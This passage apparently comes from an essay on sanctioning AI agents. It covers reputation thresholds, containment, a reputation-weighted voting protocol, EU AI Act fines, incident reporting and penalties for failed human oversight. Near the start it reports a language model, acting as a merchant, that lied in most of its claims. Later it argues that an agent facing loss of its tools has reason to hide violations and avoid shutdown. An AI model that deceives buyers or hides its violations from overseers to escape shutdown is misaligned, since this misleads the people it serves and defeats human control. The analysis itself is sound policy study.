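where a is the complaint rate for honest claims, d is the rate for false ones, and m is the margin by which the tolerance exceeds a.

If buyers complain about 5% of honest claims and 80% of false ones, a market with a 50% margin tolerates complaints about 7.5% of claims. A merchant can then lie in about 3.3% of its claims without losing reputation. If buyers complain about only 30% of false claims, it can lie in 10%. In the paper's own calculations, the harm from a rational liar rises from 0.023 to 0.088 when detection falls to 30%, and to 0.125 when the complaint rate for honest claims rises from 5% to 20%.

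A language model acting as a merchant was told to exploit the tolerance but failed. It lied far too much, with fabrication levels between 0.47 and 0.77, and lost its reputation. The penalty didn't make it honest, and it did more harm than a rational liar would have done. The loss of reputation limited that harm by reducing the merchant's exposure to buyers.

### Restricting what an agent can do

A sanction that takes away an agent's access can prevent violations without deterring the agent. For example, impounding a driver's car keeps him from driving it even if he doesn't care about losing his licence. Lawyers call this incapacitation, and for AI agents it is usually called containment.

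In *Deliberative Curation*, Johnson (2026) calls for containment of agents that share a knowledge base, requiring the system to enforce every sanction by restricting access. Many of these agents keep no memory between interactions, so an agent may not know that it was sanctioned in the previous round, and a sanction that relies on the agent to learn from it will fail.

In his protocol, each agent has a reputation of

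α / (α + β),

where α and β both start at 1. Accepted contributions and votes for the winning side raise α, while rejected contributions, votes for the losing side and sanctions raise β. An agent's reputation affects how much its vote counts and which tasks it may do:

| Tier | Requirement | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomer | Few interactions so far | Minimum voting weight, extra checks on contributions, no reviewing |
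| Established | Enough interactions and a fairly high reputation | Normal voting weight, may review |
| Trusted | A higher reputation | May also dispute accepted contributions |

Suppose each outcome adds 1 to α or β, and an agent has had eight good outcomes and two bad ones. Its reputation is 9/12, or 0.75. One sanction adds 1 to β and lowers its reputation to 9/13, or about 0.69. If reviewers need at least 0.70, the agent can no longer review. Its influence falls with each bad outcome, but it loses permissions only when its reputation falls below a threshold. One weakness is that an agent also loses reputation when it votes against a majority that is wrong.

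A ban has little effect if a banned agent can return under a new name. The protocol's restrictions on newcomers reduce this problem because an agent that starts again has almost no influence. The protocol also tries to distinguish agents that malfunction from agents that attack the system on purpose.

Johnson tested the protocol in a simulation with 100 agents of seven types. In moderately hostile conditions, its precision was 82.6%, compared with 79.1% for a simple majority vote. In more hostile conditions, the figures were 80.7% and 74.0%. Giving more weight to agents with better reputations accounted for 3.2 percentage points of the protocol's precision in moderately hostile conditions and 6.9 in more hostile ones. But the simulation never used the graduated sanctions, so it provides no evidence that they work.

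The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence for containment in general. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that in developers' tests, the safeguards used in products reduced harmful behaviour about a hundredfold. They caution that such tests combine several safeguards in one setting, so the results don't show which safeguard worked.

The choice between sudden and gradual restrictions, unlike the choice between flat and graduated fines, depends on how likely an agent that commits a violation is to cause harm later. Suppose one in ten agents that commit a minor violation will later cause 10,000 dollars of damage, and suspending an agent costs 500 dollars in lost work. Suspending every agent after its first violation is worthwhile because it prevents an average of 1,000 dollars of damage per agent. If only one in a hundred would cause the damage, a smaller restriction would be better. Agents based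 on the same model also tend to make the same errors, so a violation by one may be a reason to restrict the others.

The threat of losing access to its tools can also deter an agent that plans ahead, even if it doesn't value freedom for its own sake. Whatever its goal, the agent will find it harder to reach without them. But for the same reason, it has an incentive to hide violations and avoid being shut down, which raises Kolt's worry again.

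### Fines on developers

Companies care about money, and developers control much of what determines how an agent behaves. Lemieux and Abouzeid give developers the main responsibility for preventing most of the incident types they study. They give none to the agent, because it controls none of the conditions that led to its conduct.

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, caps fines for companies at a fixed sum or a percentage of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The cap is 35 million euros or 7% for prohibited practices, such as certain forms of social scoring, and 15 million euros or 3% for providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. The percentage is higher in both cases once turnover exceeds 500 million euros. A company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could be fined up to 1.4 billion euros for a prohibited practice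 and 600 million euros for breaking the rules on general-purpose models.

These maximums rise with a company's ability to pay, not with its gain from a violation. If the company with a turnover of 20 billion euros could save 300 million by omitting a required safeguard, a maximum fine of 600 million would deter it only if its chance of paying the fine were above 50%.

The size of the fine, up to the maximum, depends on the circumstances. Under Article 99 of the Act, which covers prohibited practices, authorities must consider the gravity and duration of the violation, the number of people affected and the damage they suffered. They must also consider whether the company acted intentionally, what it gained, whether it has paid earlier fines and whether it reported the violation itself. For general-purpose models, Article 101 requires the Commission, the EU's executive, to consider the nature,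 gravity and duration of the violation and to keep the fine proportionate.

The Act's fines are therefore loosely graduated and mix several of Raskolnikov's dimensions. But the Act gives no formula and no minimum fine, so a company cannot calculate how quickly its fine would rise as the company moved further past the limit. Whether small violations meet the slope condition depends on how authorities use their discretion.

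The Act's original timetable allowed the Commission to fine providers of general-purpose models only from August 2026, so this power is too new to provide much evidence about deterrence. The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit decisions, from August 2026 to December 2027, and the duties for another group of systems to August 2028 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*).

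Detection is also difficult because developers hold most of the evidence. Lemieux and Abouzeid note that OpenAI's monitors covered only 20% of samples in the training runs behind two reported cases, and that Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Lemieux and Abouzeid think nearly all the incidents in their study fall outside the law's definition, though they leave the final judgement to lawyers.

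Fines for reported incidents can discourage reporting. Suppose a company expects to pay 50 million euros for an incident that it reports, and outsiders have a 10% chance of discovering one that it hides. The fine for a hidden incident then has to exceed 500 million euros to make reporting worthwhile. Reducing the fine for companies that report their own violations, as Article 99 allows, lowers the fine needed for hidden incidents, but it does not give companies a reason to look for incidents they haven't noticed.

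Courts may also impose penalties after an incident. According to Blycha and colleagues, California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks that involved its models, including the one on Hugging Face. The state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards, and made misleading public statements about safety. Like Calfee and Craswell's factory owner, a developer that has to predict which safeguards a court will consider adequate may take too much care or too little.

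Blycha and colleagues also discuss strict liability, under which a company that uses an agent would pay for the harm the agent causes, however careful the company was. They warn that companies may stop using agents if they cannot manage or insure against this risk. Part of the effect would then be to reduce the use of agents instead of making it safer, as when drivers stay at home for fear of a mistaken fine.

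### Penalties for failed human oversight

The EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems and override their decisions. A client who pays for this oversight can see that a person is present, but not whether that person would notice an error. Bauer models a company that offers human oversight and promises to pay the client if the work fails. The model covers these contractual penalties, not government fines on overseers.

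If the client loses v when the work fails, and can prove the failure with probability θ, the promised payment must be at least

v/θ

to cover the client's loss on average. This is the same calculation as dividing a fine by the probability of paying it. In Bauer's model, θ is lower when the overseer's tools and the AI system rely on the same underlying model, because the two are then more likely to make the same mistakes. If v is 100,000 euros and θ is 60%, the payment must be about 167,000 euros. The company must be able to afford this, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of 1.67 times the actual loss.

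English courts can enforce a penalty larger than the client's loss if it protects a legitimate interest of the client and is not out of all proportion to that interest. Bauer assumes that maintaining skilled human oversight could count as such an interest, but only if clients can identify skilled providers by the penalties those providers promise to pay. Clients can do this only if courts enforce large penalties. The maximum enforceable penalty therefore depends partly on what everyone expects it to be.

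In the model, this produces two stable outcomes for England. The maximum settles at a higher level if people expect courts to enforce more than 1.77 times the loss, but if they expect less, it falls until courts enforce only compensation for the loss. Bauer finds that compensation is the only stable outcome in the United States and Austria. A long enough withdrawal of insurance could also push England to the lower outcome by leaving providers unable to pay large penalties, and restoring the insurance would not reverse the change.

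These figures are illustrations more than predictions. Bauer, who runs a compliance advisory firm, chose the model's values from legal sources and earlier calculations instead of estimating them from data. The higher outcome also requires courts to accept maintaining human skill as a legitimate interest, and Bauer knows of no court that has done so.
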